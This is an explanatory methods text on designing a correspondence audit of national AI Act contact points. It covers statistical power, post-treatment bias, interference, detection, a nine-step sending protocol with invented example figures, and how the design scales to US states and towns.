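A researcher can vary several features at once without splitting her sample, because every enquiry includes one version of each feature. But 216 enquiries are too few to study combinations of features. To test whether authorities neglect foreigners more when the question is hard, she has to compare the domestic-foreign gap for hard questions with the gap for easy ones, which doubles the smallest detectable difference to about 34 percentage points. Testing all five features separately also gives her a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, so it is better to name one main feature beforehand and treat the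 others as exploratory. Domestic against foreign is a good choice, because the EU's single market depends on firms being able to deal with authorities abroad and Köhler and colleagues found large gaps.

### Five ways to get a wrong answer

Post-treatment bias, the error of comparing only the offices that replied, is easy to commit because replies are what the auditor has in front of her. Here is an invented result:

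| | Domestic senders | Foreign senders |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries sent | 108 | 108 |
| Replies | 65 | 49 |
| Correct replies | 39 | 34 |
| Correct, as a share of replies | 60% | 69% |
| Correct, as a share of enquiries sent | 36% | 31% |

Foreigners seem to get better answers when only the replies are compared, but this may be because officials answered them only when the question was easy. Leaving out unanswered enquiries can therefore bias the comparison. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* found this kind of mistake in 46.7% of the experimental articles it reviewed in political science journals from 2012 to 2014.

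Coppock showed that the result depends on how unanswered emails are treated, using data from White and colleagues, who had compared how friendly election officials' replies were. Among the replies, those to Latino names scored 3.5 points lower, which could be chance. When Coppock counted every unanswered email as not friendly, the gap was 6.1 points, clearly more than chance. In the 719 matched pairs where both offices had replied, the gap was 5.6 points (as corrected in *Errata*), but that estimate is valid only if those offices would have answered either name. Without such an assumption, the effect among offices that answer everybody could be anywhere from 66 points against Latino senders to 65 in their favour.

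The practical remedy is therefore to count unanswered enquiries as failures, as the main figure on the scoring sheet already does. The drawback is that this figure combines whether people get an answer with how good the answer is. An auditor cannot tell from 216 enquiries whether the replies themselves are worse for foreigners.

Interference between enquiries usually makes a difference in treatment look smaller than it is. Suppose authorities would answer 60% of domestic firms and 45% of foreign ones. If, in a third of cases, the official who gets the foreign firm's question remembers a similar one from a domestic firm and treats both the same way, the foreign rate rises to 50% and the measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 10. Interference can also cross borders, because national authorities meet under the European AI Board, where the European Commission says they exchange expertise. Varying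 the wording and leaving several weeks between enquiries reduces the risk. If the researcher also randomises the order, she can check whether the gap narrows during the year, although it could also narrow because officials learn on the job.

Detection inflates the measured response rate. If officials recognise one enquiry in ten as a test and answer all of those, an authority with a true response rate of 50% will score 55%. To reduce this risk, Kline and colleagues gave each applicant to the same company a different email address and telephone number. Using real firms that write from their own addresses provides the same protection at no cost.

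Holidays and staff turnover matter most in small authorities. If the only person on the help desk is away for four weeks and all eight enquiries arrive in that time, the authority may score zero. If the auditor spreads the enquiries over 40 weeks, about one of the eight will arrive during the absence.

If six contact points pass their questions to the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the auditor has 22 sources of answers instead of 27, and one mistake by the desk lowers the scores of all six countries. She should record who signed each reply and report those countries as a group for the questions the desk answered. She could also send one person too many enquiries. In Cyprus, one commissioner holds three roles and would get 24 enquiries if she sent eight for each role.

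### The protocol, applied to 27 contact points

1. The auditor lists the offices and fixes a date for the list. For each country she needs the channel meant for the public, which may not be the contact point's own address. In Germany, Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* gives an address that serves the Commission and other countries' contact points. The same agency became the central complaints body under a law in force since 29 July 2026, as Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports. An enquiry to the first address could fail although the agency handles the public well. She should check the Commission's list against another, such as the database of the ADAPT Centre, which takes 60 of its 72 entries from primary sources and includes bodies that the Commission's portals do not yet show. Countries without an office stay on the list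 as blanks. Suppose she finds 24 working channels and three blanks.

2. She recruits genuine senders, since an honest design can answer her question. Four small firms in each of the 24 countries are enough if each writes twice, once to its own authority and once to the authority of another country where it sells. That makes 96 firms and 192 enquiries. The same firms then supply both the domestic and the foreign enquiries, so differences between firms cannot explain a gap.

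3. She runs a pilot on offices outside the study. Köhler and colleagues tried their letters in two of China's least populated provinces to learn the procedures and train their assistants. She could use Norway's communications authority, which is due to coordinate AI supervision there, and a few data protection authorities. The pilot should show whether the senders' messages reach the inbox and whether the markers agree.

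4. She registers her plan with a public registry before sending anything. It names the main outcome, the main feature, the deadline, the borders of the bands, and the treatment of shared desks and of messages that bounce. Köhler and colleagues counted bounced emails, eight in Germany and 79 in the United States, as non-responses. That is fair if the address is the one the office publishes and she copied it correctly. The plan has to stay private until the last deadline has passed, because it contains the questions.

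5. She staggers the sending. Each authority gets two questions of each type (contact, routing, rule and judgement), and a computer decides at random which of the two comes from the domestic firm. It also shuffles the order of the eight and picks a day for each within successive five-week periods, skipping August and the end of December.

6. Every sender whose enquiry is unanswered after 30 days sends one reminder. Köhler and colleagues reminded only the American cities, which made their response rate hard to compare with the others, and some of its later rise may have been late replies rather than an effect of the reminder. The auditor closes each enquiry after 14 weeks, the longest deadline for guidance that data protection authorities reported to Puljak et al., and publishes the rates before and after the reminder.

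7. After the last deadline, she tells each authority which messages belonged to the study and asks whether anyone noticed, which is her best evidence on detection and interference.

8. Each authority gets its own results and four weeks to dispute the marking or explain a silence.

9. She releases the questions, the answer key, the score and date of every enquiry, and the code for the analysis. She withholds the text of replies that would identify an official.

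Sending the enquiries takes about 40 weeks and waiting for the last replies takes another 14, so the whole audit, including the pilot and the marking, takes more than a year. The list of offices may go out of date in that time. Denmark, for example, could gain a supervisor for deepfakes halfway through the audit if its parliament passes the lapsed AI bill. The auditor should keep the offices on her list and note any change.

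Suppose the 192 enquiries bring 84 correct replies in time, or 44% of those sent. If she also counts the 24 enquiries that nobody in the three blank countries could have answered, the rate drops to 39% of 216, which is closer to what the public in the EU can expect. In this example, five authorities fall in the top band, 11 in the middle and eight at the bottom.

Domestic firms got correct replies to 47 of their 96 enquiries (49%) and foreign firms to 37 of their 96 (39%). The gap is about 10 points, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of foreign firms to 23 in favour of domestic firms. The researcher should report that authorities may favour domestic firms, but that the audit was too small to settle the question. Repeating the audit the next year and pooling the results would narrow the interval by almost a third.

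### Fifty states or thousands of towns

Sending eight enquiries to each of the 50 US states would give 400 in total and lower the smallest detectable difference to about 13 points. Everyone would write in English, which removes translation as a source of error, and "foreign" would mean "from another state". The answer key would be harder to write because the states have no common AI law. Where a state has not named an office to receive reports about AI, the attorney general's consumer complaints office is a reasonable place to write to. The auditor could compare all 50 states on contact and routing questions, with a separate key for each state, and ask about rules only where a state has some. Attorneys general often bring cases together, so she should also expect them to discuss the enquiries with each other.

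There are enough local bodies, such as town councils that use AI to process benefit claims, for the auditor to send each one a single enquiry. One reply is not enough to score a town, but sending one enquiry to each of about 3,100 towns would reveal a five-point difference between two kinds of sender, and no office would receive two messages to compare. Köhler and colleagues assigned their letters separately within each state or province, so that every region got a similar share of each version, and the auditor should do the same.

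She can also compare countries or types of council by their averages. With 60 towns in a country, she can estimate its response rate to within about 13 percentage points, and with 400, to within about five. Each office would spend little time replying, but at 45 minutes a reply, 3,100 replies would take more than 2,300 hours of public employees' time, about 14 times as much as the audit of 27 contact points.
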